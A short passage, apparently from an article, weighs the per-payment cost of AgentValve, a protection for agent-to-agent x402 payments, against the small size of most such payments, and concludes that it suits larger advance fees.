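AgentValve is also expensive for small jobs. Approving a typical payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21, while most of the x402 payments that Chainalysis counted were for $0.10 or less. A buyer of such services could often do without the protection and stop using a provider that cheats it. AgentValve makes more sense for paying a translation agent that asks for a substantial fee in advance.
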